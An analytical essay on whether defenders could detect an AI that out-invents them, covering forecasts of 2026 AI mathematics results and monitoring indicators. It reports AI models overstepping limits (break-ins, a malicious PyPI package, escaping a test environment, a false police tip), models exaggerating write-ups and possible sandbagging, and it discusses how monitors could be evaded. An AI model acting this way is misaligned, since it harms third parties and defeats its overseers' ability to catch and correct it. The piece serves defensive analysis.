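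Their argument is a good answer to the claim that AI must be harmless because nobody can name the weapon it would use. It also implies that more spying might not help. Yudkowsky has said in interviews that medieval craftsmen could build an air conditioner from a complete drawing and still be surprised by the cold air, because they would not know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure.

But knowing who is smarter is not enough to predict the winner. Even a far smarter player cannot beat a competent opponent at noughts and crosses, because good play always forces a draw. In chess, a weaker player who starts with enough extra pieces will win. People begin with nearly all the factories, laboratories and armies, so the outcome depends on whether a smarter adversary could overcome that advantage by thinking better.

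Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the real world has many more moves than chess and that people do not know all of its rules. They compare humanity to the Aztecs meeting soldiers with guns, although local allies and disease did much of the damage in the Spanish conquest. The point about unknown rules is plausible, especially in biology, where scientists still understand many processes poorly, but it does not show that these rules would allow a decisive attack with few resources.

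The argument also gives a defender nothing to measure. If an unforeseen method would leave no recognisable trace, a lack of warning signs is equally likely whether or not the AI has found such a method. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a lack of warning signs should neither reassure the defender nor count as support for Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Experiments, materials and time

Critics reply that thinking is only one part of building a weapon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Inventors can learn some things only by testing their inventions in the world, and the harm that mistakes can do limits how fast they can test. The makers of self-driving cars, for example, had to gain experience on real roads before they could expand safely. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt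 that many real tasks are like chess, where human limits leave a machine so much room to do better. They think control over resources matters more than intelligence alone.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) would place this view in the replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work but not to produce a military technology that lets one side defeat all the others. Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the extinction doctrine, which predicts that people will lose control of superintelligent AI and that the likely result is human extinction or permanent loss of power. A defender choosing indicators mainly needs to know how much an AI could achieve before it had to act in the physical world.

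Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for products than for weapons. A car company has to satisfy regulators and sell a vehicle that works almost every time. An attacker needs no customers, and one success may be enough. But an attacker still needs to experiment, because skipping tests raises the risk of failure, and a failed attack may expose the programme.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take a middle position. They expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, because researchers in these fields can make progress by reasoning or simulation. They expect less speedup in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. A defender could therefore expect a new drug or physical weapon to leave more traces than a new attack on a cipher, because an AI might discover the attack entirely inside a computer.

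One reply is that a better scientist can learn more from each experiment, and from the many already published. Yudkowsky took this idea very far in another 2008 essay, *That Alien Message*, where he claimed that a superintelligence would have thought of general relativity by the third video frame of a falling apple. He did not claim that it would know the theory was true. Three frames fit Newton's theory equally well, and a weapon builder usually has to know which theory is right.

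Good theory can sometimes replace a test. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the complete weapon, because its physicists were confident that the simple design would work. They were less sure of the plutonium design, so they tested it in New Mexico. A rival with air filters like those that detected the Soviet test in 1949 might have learned of the plutonium bomb before its use, but not of the uranium one. A better scientist might be able to skip more such tests.

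Better methods also reduce the need for materials and energy. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that older gaseous diffusion plants used, so Vannevar Bush's search for large power stations in wartime Germany would have been nearly useless for detecting them. But no method can extract more uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, which is about 0.7 per cent. Anyone who wants 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount international inspectors treat as significant for a bomb, therefore needs at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium. A superior adversary would face the same limit, but could avoid it by choosing a different weapon.

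Some steps also take a minimum amount of time. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes needs about ten hours to produce a billion descendants, however clever its designer was, but ten hours doesn't give a government much warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the history of the 20th century had run ten times faster, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Inspectors who visited once a year could have missed the entire programme.

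The critics are right that an adversary cannot produce a physical weapon by thought alone, so most programmes to build one would probably leave traces. But those traces could be small, late or hard to recognise.

### Which indicators survive

Indicators that depend on a particular weapon or method lose the most value against a smarter adversary, because the defender has to know the weapon or method in advance. Indicators tied to inputs depend less on this knowledge, because many different projects need electricity, computing power, money, laboratory equipment or people to carry out experiments. Indicators tied to effects don't require the defender to understand the method. The medieval craftsmen, for example, could have felt the cold air from the air conditioner without being able to explain how it worked.

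Inputs and effects are useful in opposite ways. The table extends the earlier example. It starts from the same 2 per cent probability and uses invented figures for both inputs and effects.

| Indicator | Seen if the programme exists | Seen if it does not | Probability after a sighting | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets for a known weapon | 80% | 5% | 25% | 0.4% |
| The same, with concealment or a likely unknown route | 20% | 5% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
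| A general input, such as heavy use of electricity | 90% | 50% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| An unexplained effect | 10% | 0.1% | 67% | 1.8% |

A general input such as electricity is poor evidence of a weapon because many innocent projects need it. Its absence is reassuring only if the adversary cannot do without it, and a method that needed a fiftieth of the electricity might go unnoticed among ordinary users. The defender therefore has to work out the minimum a weapon would need from physics where possible, not from what its own engineers currently need.

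An unexplained effect can justify serious alarm if the defender knows how often similar effects happen by chance. German naval officers could see that Allied patrols were finding too many of their submarines' meetings without knowing how the Allies read Enigma. But effects usually appear only when the adversary tests or uses the capability, so their absence before then is very weak evidence that the adversary lacks it. The first effects give useful warning only if they are small enough for the defender to survive and investigate.

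## How well the AI results of 2026 were foreseen

Researchers had been publishing forecasts about AI for years before 2026, when AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems in large numbers, so we can compare what people expected with what happened. A forecast can be wrong about the kind of ability, the date or the size of the change. Being wrong about the kind of ability is usually worst for a defender, who can speed up preparations if a danger comes early but will have made none for a danger nobody thought of.

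### The mathematical results

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

The largest single release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper prices very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

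One of these results concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis (RH) of 1859 states that all the zeros inside a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver at each edge of the strip. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. The mathematician Frank Calegari called this a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". On 20 November, 45 days later, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis.

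Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly because so many terms cancel. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The companies published their proofs on the same day, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other on this problem.

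### Forecasts of mathematical ability

Forecasters rarely ask about individual theorems. Many of their questions about what AI would achieve in mathematics by a given date concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, published their estimates of the chance that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025. Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to specialists and to superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about research mathematics as well.

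AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* also gives a simple base rate from before the AI results. It followed conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half of those still open were resolved in each 100-year period. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.35 problems out of every 100 open ones in six months.

| Forecast or base rate | Date | Outcome | Main error |
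|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, specialists 8.6% | 2022 | Gold in July 2025 | Date |
| The same: Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky at least 16% | 2022 | Gold in July 2025 | Date |
| Even chance that AI could solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis: more than 20 years away | 2023 | Solved in November 2026 | Date |
| About 0.35 of 100 open problems resolved in six months | Data updated in 2020 | 32 | Size, by a factor of about 90 |

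On the Brier score, the squared-error measure Friedman used, the superforecasters score 0.95 for the Olympiad question, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent. The specialists score 0.84 and Yudkowsky 0.71 or better. One event cannot show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because things with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen. But this outcome counts in Yudkowsky's favour, because he had given it about seven times the probability that the superforecasters had.

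The survey's error is harder to excuse, since thousands of people who worked on AI were wrong by about two decades just three years before the answer came. The forecast would still be wrong even if a strict respondent discounted Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis because a person took part, since OpenAI's model had already solved hundreds of other problems by a standard procedure.

AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its base rate, but the rate fits djbinder's count of the earlier human record, which was below one problem a year. The trend was a good guide while human mathematicians did all the work, but it contained no information about what would happen once AI began working on the problems too.

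Some people correctly predicted the kind of ability AI would have, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, who had listed mathematics among the fields that AI would speed up most. Others wrongly expected AI to be good mainly at finding counterexamples, where a computer can try many cases until one breaks a rule. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on djbinder's 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's October release.

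The mathematicians who commented in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had made different errors. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, had expected such a day, but "maybe something like one year later". Tim Santens had thought the October result on the zeta function was "complete science fiction". Both were recalling their expectations after the event, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the dated forecasts.

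### How much notice the summer gave

Two months before the October release, OpenAI had announced results on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. The results came from an early version of its then-unreleased model, Astra. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a daily log of AI news, noted on 1 August that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

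Outsiders had to guess the success rate. A writer at the newsletter Understanding AI thought it was probably at most 1 to 5 per cent, and pointed to a list of 50 open problems kept by the research group Epoch AI, of which AI had solved three, mostly the less interesting ones. Applied to the 4,000 problems OpenAI later attempted, the guess would have predicted 40 to 200 solutions. OpenAI's model fully solved about 234. The guess was therefore quite useful for October, although it was originally about a different set of problems. But nobody outside the company knew that it would try 4,000.

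Despite the warning signs, people remained unsure about timing. On 22 September, two weeks before the release, the mathematician Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that nobody could predict where the field would be in "even three months". This was accurate, but it gave universities and funders nothing to plan around. Ordinary users' failures were also a poor guide to what the developer's best system could do. Wu had tried one of the October problems with ChatGPT many times without success, and guessed that he had lacked the newest model or enough computing power.

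### Cryptography

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice systems hide secrets in problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and governments are adopting them because they are meant to resist quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The fourth describes a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra structure.

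The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024, a typical quasi-polynomial formula gives about 10^30 steps, while an exponential one gives about 10^308. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main American standards. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards.

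Cryptographers had long known that an attack of this kind might appear. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum attack on a central lattice problem, and other researchers found a fatal error in it about a week later. In March 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, chose a backup for ML-KEM that relies on different mathematics, in case someone found a weakness in lattices. Choosing a backup is useful even if no one can predict who will find a weakness or when, and it costs much less than an emergency replacement.

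A more specific sign came in late July, when, according to Willison's log, Anthropic announced that it had used Claude to find other cryptographic weaknesses, at a cost of $100,000. Anyone who read the announcement had four months' notice that AI could do original work in cryptography, though not that it would be applied to lattices.

News of separate discoveries about cryptography already in use came out the same week. The discoveries remain unpublished, but they led US officials to urge a faster switch to the new standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders don't know what the discoveries are, so they can't say whether anyone foresaw them. But they can infer from the officials' advice, as they could from the odd tables in DES, that someone knows a method missing from the open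 literature.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and measures how often reviewers judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

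Anthropic's figures also give about 21 per cent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who predicted an eightfold rise in 13 months would have been right about those two models but still have missed the best score by half. The index began with a single low score, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

Broader forecasts about work had already been changing quickly. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, whereas a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. An expert estimate that can move 13 years in one year is too unstable to base a long plan on.

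Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, made a more modest forecast. In February 2026 he tested AI on his own tasks. It failed all of them, but he predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. Eight months later, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested recent models on a wider set of the group's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two averaged 65 per cent on the graders' criteria. In November Epoch reported that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, fully met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Ho was right that AI would get better at this work, and his forecast has three years left to run.

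The index measures what AI can do, not how much employers use it. The high score is therefore weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades. But the score does make it harder to argue that the limits of the technology itself will slow that change.

### Where AI fell short

The clearest counter-evidence comes from AI research, the field whose rapid automation many people feared most. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. Researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, but neither tested model had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI processors and no internet access.

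OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to achieve 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the legitimate part achieved only 15 per cent when given equal training time. The model also seemed to have copied earlier techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, so that luck would eventually make a useless method look better, and their write-ups exaggerated their findings.

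Newer models probably had the human paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the published method, but it still fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

This is one test of one invention, and Owen and Bye still call the pace of progress exceptionally fast. But it shows that people who inferred general research ability from the mathematics would have been wrong about the kind of ability the models had. A likely reason is that a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can keep searching until it finds one that passes. Training experiments give noisy results, so a long search will turn up some that look good only by chance.

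A low score is also not always reassuring, because a model may deliberately score below its ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, considered this unlikely for GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### Did pretraining loss give earlier notice?

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it is trained on tasks such as programming and rewarded for success. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. If the model gave every correct next word a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2.

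On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures since 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it.

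The factor of seven could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of text.

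Benchmarks changed pace at a different time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number.

| Period | OpenAI's pretraining loss | Benchmark measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Almost flat | Epoch's index sped up by 90% in April, and METR's measure of task length by 40% in October |
| 2026 | Fell about seven times as fast from February | No matching change of pace |

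Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* points out that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers create these models largely through reinforcement learning, whose effects loss does not measure. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss had hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone who tracked only loss would have thought OpenAI was making no progress, even though its models learned to win Olympiad medals in that period.

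In 2026 the order was reversed. The fall in loss began about five months before OpenAI announced its first ten mathematical results, and benchmark indexes showed nothing unusual at the time. METR's staff have hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use long answers, a skill that benchmarks would reward even when loss stays the same. Anthropic's chief scientist writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds.

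Loss was therefore an earlier sign in this instance, but only for people inside OpenAI. The public first saw the figures two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even insiders would have had trouble drawing a useful warning from them. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Insiders might have inferred from a sharp fall that something large was coming, but not that it would be mathematics.

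Part of the fall in loss may have been predictable from outside. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with much more computing power. If so, the fall was partly catching up, and the new pace might not last. Anthropic's record fits this explanation. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because its loss had not been so flat before.

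A comment written before 2026 on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* supports this explanation. The commenter expected training compute to keep growing until 2026, when companies would finish data centres that use a gigawatt of electricity, and expected the growth to be visible in the resulting models. The commenter was right about the cause and the approximate date, and relied on construction that anyone could observe, but did not predict what the models would be able to do.

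*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) separated benchmark scores by company and found that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Someone who combined the companies' scores could mistake Anthropic's later change for a second acceleration of the whole field.

### What the companies chose to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of these results themselves and had reasons to publicize them. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which protests a mathematics event that both companies supplied with computing credits, accuses AI companies of treating research mathematics as "an advertising opportunity". Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians whose views Proofs and Prompts collected, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems or how often it failed. Only ten of the October proofs came with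 the instructions the model had received.

A company that announces its successes but not its failures makes its system look more reliable than it is. This hardly affects djbinder's count, because a famous problem stays solved however many others the model failed on. Companies may also delay an announcement, which makes the ability look newer than it is, so forecasters who predicted a later date may have been wrong by more than the published dates suggest.

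Independent evaluators can see more, but they can't always publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, drawing on wide access to internal information. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

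## What could be monitored in an AI that out-invents its defenders

Defenders detected past weapons programmes through things their builders needed, such as very pure calcium, trained physicists and test sites. An AI system that knew more science than its defenders would still need chips and electricity for its research. To build a physical weapon, it would also need people or robots to handle the materials. Most of the old signs therefore have a counterpart in AI, although some would appear too late to be useful or would be hard to tell from ordinary business.

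The lead times below are rough estimates of how long before a capability's first use a defender could see each trace.

| Historical trace | AI counterpart | Likely lead time | Innocent explanations | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and factories | Chips, electricity, laboratory orders, robots | A year or more for new buildings, weeks for orders from existing suppliers | Ordinary AI services, research and manufacturing | Chip makers, power companies, suppliers |
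| People and money | Accounts, contractors, payments | Days to months | New businesses, honest AI agents | Banks, phone and email companies, freelance sites |
| Silence | Withheld results, poor test scores | Months or none | Commercial secrecy, real inability | The developer's staff, auditors |
| Tests | Laboratory experiments, probing of computer systems | Minutes to months | Ordinary research, security testing | Laboratories, network operators, the developer |
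| Effects | Unexplained losses and failures | None for the first victim | Accidents, criminals, chance | Victims, insurers, security agencies |

### Materials, people and money

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare advanced AI chips to uranium and want governments to know reliably where the chips are. The comparison works well for finding large AI projects, because developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and a big data centre takes a year or more to build in plain view. But it is a poor guide to finding out what an AI is doing, because uranium has few uses apart from reactors and bombs, whereas the same chips can answer customers' questions, prove theorems or design a weapon.

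Laboratory orders are a more specific thing to monitor. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse requests for known pathogens, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite this screening as a model for AI companies. But a smarter adversary might order a sequence that matches no known pathogen. The supplier would then have to rely on knowing who the customer was and why they wanted it.

An AI without a body or a bank account needs other people's services. In a security test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given it a real connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model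 needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It could not find a free number, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one but failed. It eventually found a free email provider that worked.

Several companies could have seen part of this, but each part looked like the spam and petty fraud they deal with every day. Their routine checks slowed the model down but didn't reveal that an AI was behind the requests.

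Defectors and prisoners were valuable to earlier defenders because they could talk, and an AI's human helpers could talk too. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were using its models without permission. The contractors had obtained a digital key through a flaw, and the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. People were responsible in this case, but an AI that hired contractors would run the same risk of someone reporting it. Defenders would lose this source of warning if the AI did its research alone.

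### Silence, tests and effects

Georgy Flerov could infer a secret bomb project from missing papers because physicists had been publishing so many. An AI has no similar habit of publishing that observers could notice stopping, and its developer may keep results secret for commercial reasons. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, warns against taking comfort in the absence of announced breakthroughs, since a country that made one would try to hide it.

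An auditor inside the company could find results that the company had withheld by comparing the problems staff gave a model with the results they got back. The comparison would reveal little about results the model itself withheld, because a model that fails on purpose can leave the same record as one that cannot do the work.

Tests are easier to see, in principle. In another of the 2026 incidents, an Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet before breaking into one company's system. But criminals and security researchers also scan the internet all the time. Claude models entered the systems of three organisations in these incidents, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

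An AI's effects may turn up in unlikely places. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had taken over an obscure German wiki and used it as a message board (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The owner of one small website could notice such strange entries without knowing what they were for, but would find it hard to tell an important sign from vandalism.

The National Research Council committee of 2005 advised starting technology warning with the defender's own strengths, by asking which capabilities the United States could not do without and what might threaten them. A government could apply the same method to AI by listing what it depends on, such as encryption, electricity and disease control, and deciding what an unexplained failure in each would look like. Hospitals, banks and power companies would then know what to report, and an agency that received all the reports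 could look for a pattern.

The committee also recommended adding new indicators from commercial science, including confidential talks with industry researchers, to the older methods for finding secret work. It wanted a disciplined approach but warned that too much rigour could create "a new set of blinders". This is a serious danger with a superior adversary, because staff who carefully monitor a fixed list may feel safer than they are.

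The National Research Council also used cost as a guide, sorting technologies into those that anyone could buy off the shelf, those that needed up to a few hundred thousand dollars, and those that needed millions or billions and were mostly open only to states. AI quickly makes such a classification outdated. The $100,000 that Anthropic spent on finding cryptographic weaknesses with Claude falls in the middle group. An agency that watched only states and large companies for this kind of work would miss many others who can now afford it.

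### What the owner of the machines can inspect

As long as an AI stays on a company's machines, the company can record everything the AI writes and, if it becomes worried, switch the AI off. No intelligence service could monitor or stop a rival's scientists this way.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models read, wrote and did. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four break-ins the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. At five minutes each, people would have needed almost 400 working years to read the flagged transcripts.

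The search therefore depended on an AI from the same family as the models under investigation. That is reasonable while the models are merely careless, but if a hostile model had worked out a plan, another copy might recognise it and not report it.

An AI's owner can also replay its decisions under different conditions, which Cold War analysts could never do with Soviet decisions. After Claude Mythos 5 treated real systems as part of its simulation, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm.

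But a complete record is useful only if someone can understand it. Researchers can read a model's written reasoning much more easily than the billions of numbers inside it, but a model may do important work without writing it down. Even an honest account of its reasoning might be too advanced for them to follow. Generous and colleagues add that developers train AI on public descriptions of how defenders detect bad behaviour, and compare this practice to giving an adversary the war plans. In 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in one leading laboratory's internal monitoring.

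Defenders lose this advantage if the AI escapes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Defenders also have no right to inspect a rival state's machines, and nobody can track every copy of a model that the public can download.

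### How long detection took in 2026

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police nine days later, on 7 October. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which relies on other news reports.

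The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police had the message but no reason to suspect an AI. Anthropic could have known what its model had been doing, but took ten weeks to find out. Other incidents at the company took from an hour to several months to discover.

| Incident | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
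|---|---|---|
| Malicious package on PyPI | About an hour | The registry's automatic security checks removed it |
| Contractors' misuse of models | Several weeks | A tip from outside |
| False police tip | 72 days | Anthropic's own investigation |
| Break-ins at three organisations | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | A review after OpenAI reported a similar incident |
| A fourth break-in | Six to eight months | Anthropic was collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator |

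Most of these delays happened because nobody was looking. Anthropic's staff began their review on 23 July and found all three break-ins by the next day, although only six of the 141,006 test runs they searched contained one. Evidence of the earliest break-in had been in the company's files since April. The registry acted sooner because it checked new packages automatically, but 15 computers had already run the harmful code.

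Anthropic says Claude did not try to hide its actions in the four break-ins. A model that did try might take much longer to catch, and the delay would matter more if the model were doing research very quickly. At ten times the human pace, an AI could do about two years' work in the 72 days it took to find the police tip.

Defences usually take longer than that to build. Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as an attempt to keep two clocks together, one for building defences and the other for scientific progress. In their example, the trend in protein structure prediction from 1994 to 2016 suggested that scientists would not match the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. AlphaFold reached that accuracy in 2020, so a planner who knew the field well in 2016 could still have been wrong by half a century.

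Automatic monitors can react faster than people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a staff member. In staff tests, the company's newer tools also stopped every case in its October report, but that is weak evidence that they would stop behaviour nobody has seen yet. False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. If it wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, a search of 481 million transcripts would produce about 48,000 false alarms.

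### A weapon that needs a factory

Suppose an AI designs a physical weapon that no one else has thought of. The table compares a hypothetical human programme with two ways the AI might build the weapon, assuming that the AI designs 20 times as fast as the humans and tests in half the time.

| Stage | Human programme | AI builds a factory | AI hires existing factories | Main traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
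| Design | 24 months | About 1 month | About 1 month | Computing records |
| Preparing production | 12 months | 12 months | 2 months | Orders, building work, electricity |
| Tests | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | Trial sites, accidents, debris |
| Production | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | Bulk materials, transport |
| Total | 48 months | 22 months | 12 months | |

The AI shortens design from half of the programme to a small part of it. Because design is the hardest stage to see from outside, the defender loses less warning than the AI's speed might suggest. If the AI builds its own factory, suppliers and neighbours have about 21 months to notice. During that time a government can stop deliveries, question the people involved or cut off the power.

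Hiring existing factories leaves only 11 months, and each contractor sees one harmless-looking part. Suppose ten suppliers each receive an order that a weapon-maker is 1.5 times as likely to place as an innocent firm is. If the defender starts with the 2 per cent suspicion from the magnet example, one order raises it to only about 3 per cent. All ten together would raise it to 54 per cent if they were independent.

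Ten suspicious orders are unlikely to be independent pieces of evidence, because an honest firm setting up production might place the same ten. An agency that collected the orders would still know where to send an inspector, and inspections seem to have helped with nuclear programmes. The inspector could notice that a busy factory had no believable customers without understanding the weapon.

All this depends on the weapon needing a lot of material. A weapon that an accomplice could make in a small laboratory might not require ten suppliers, and the defender might have only weeks.

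### A code-breaking method that needs only computation

Suppose the AI is looking for a fast way to factor the large numbers that protect much of the world's internet traffic. Generous and colleagues use this problem to show how AI changes the cost of research. Six human specialists on $20,000 a month each would cost about $1.4 million a year and might produce one promising idea. An AI system can generate and test 1,000 new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents per algorithm, $1.4 million would pay for almost five million attempts. Nearly all of them may be worthless, but the AI needs only one that works, and it can easily discard the failures because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors together.

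This search requires no supplies, contractors or laboratory. The AI can create its own keys and practise on them, so it doesn't need to touch anyone else's system. A company that rents out computers would see a short burst of ordinary work.

The only trace of an invention before it is used may therefore be in the AI's own records. The developer could read them but would also have to recognise that something was wrong. By the end of 2026 AI systems were doing so much approved work in mathematics and cryptography that another calculation about prime numbers would hardly stand out. A reviewer might do better to check whether anyone had asked for the work and whether the AI had reported the result.

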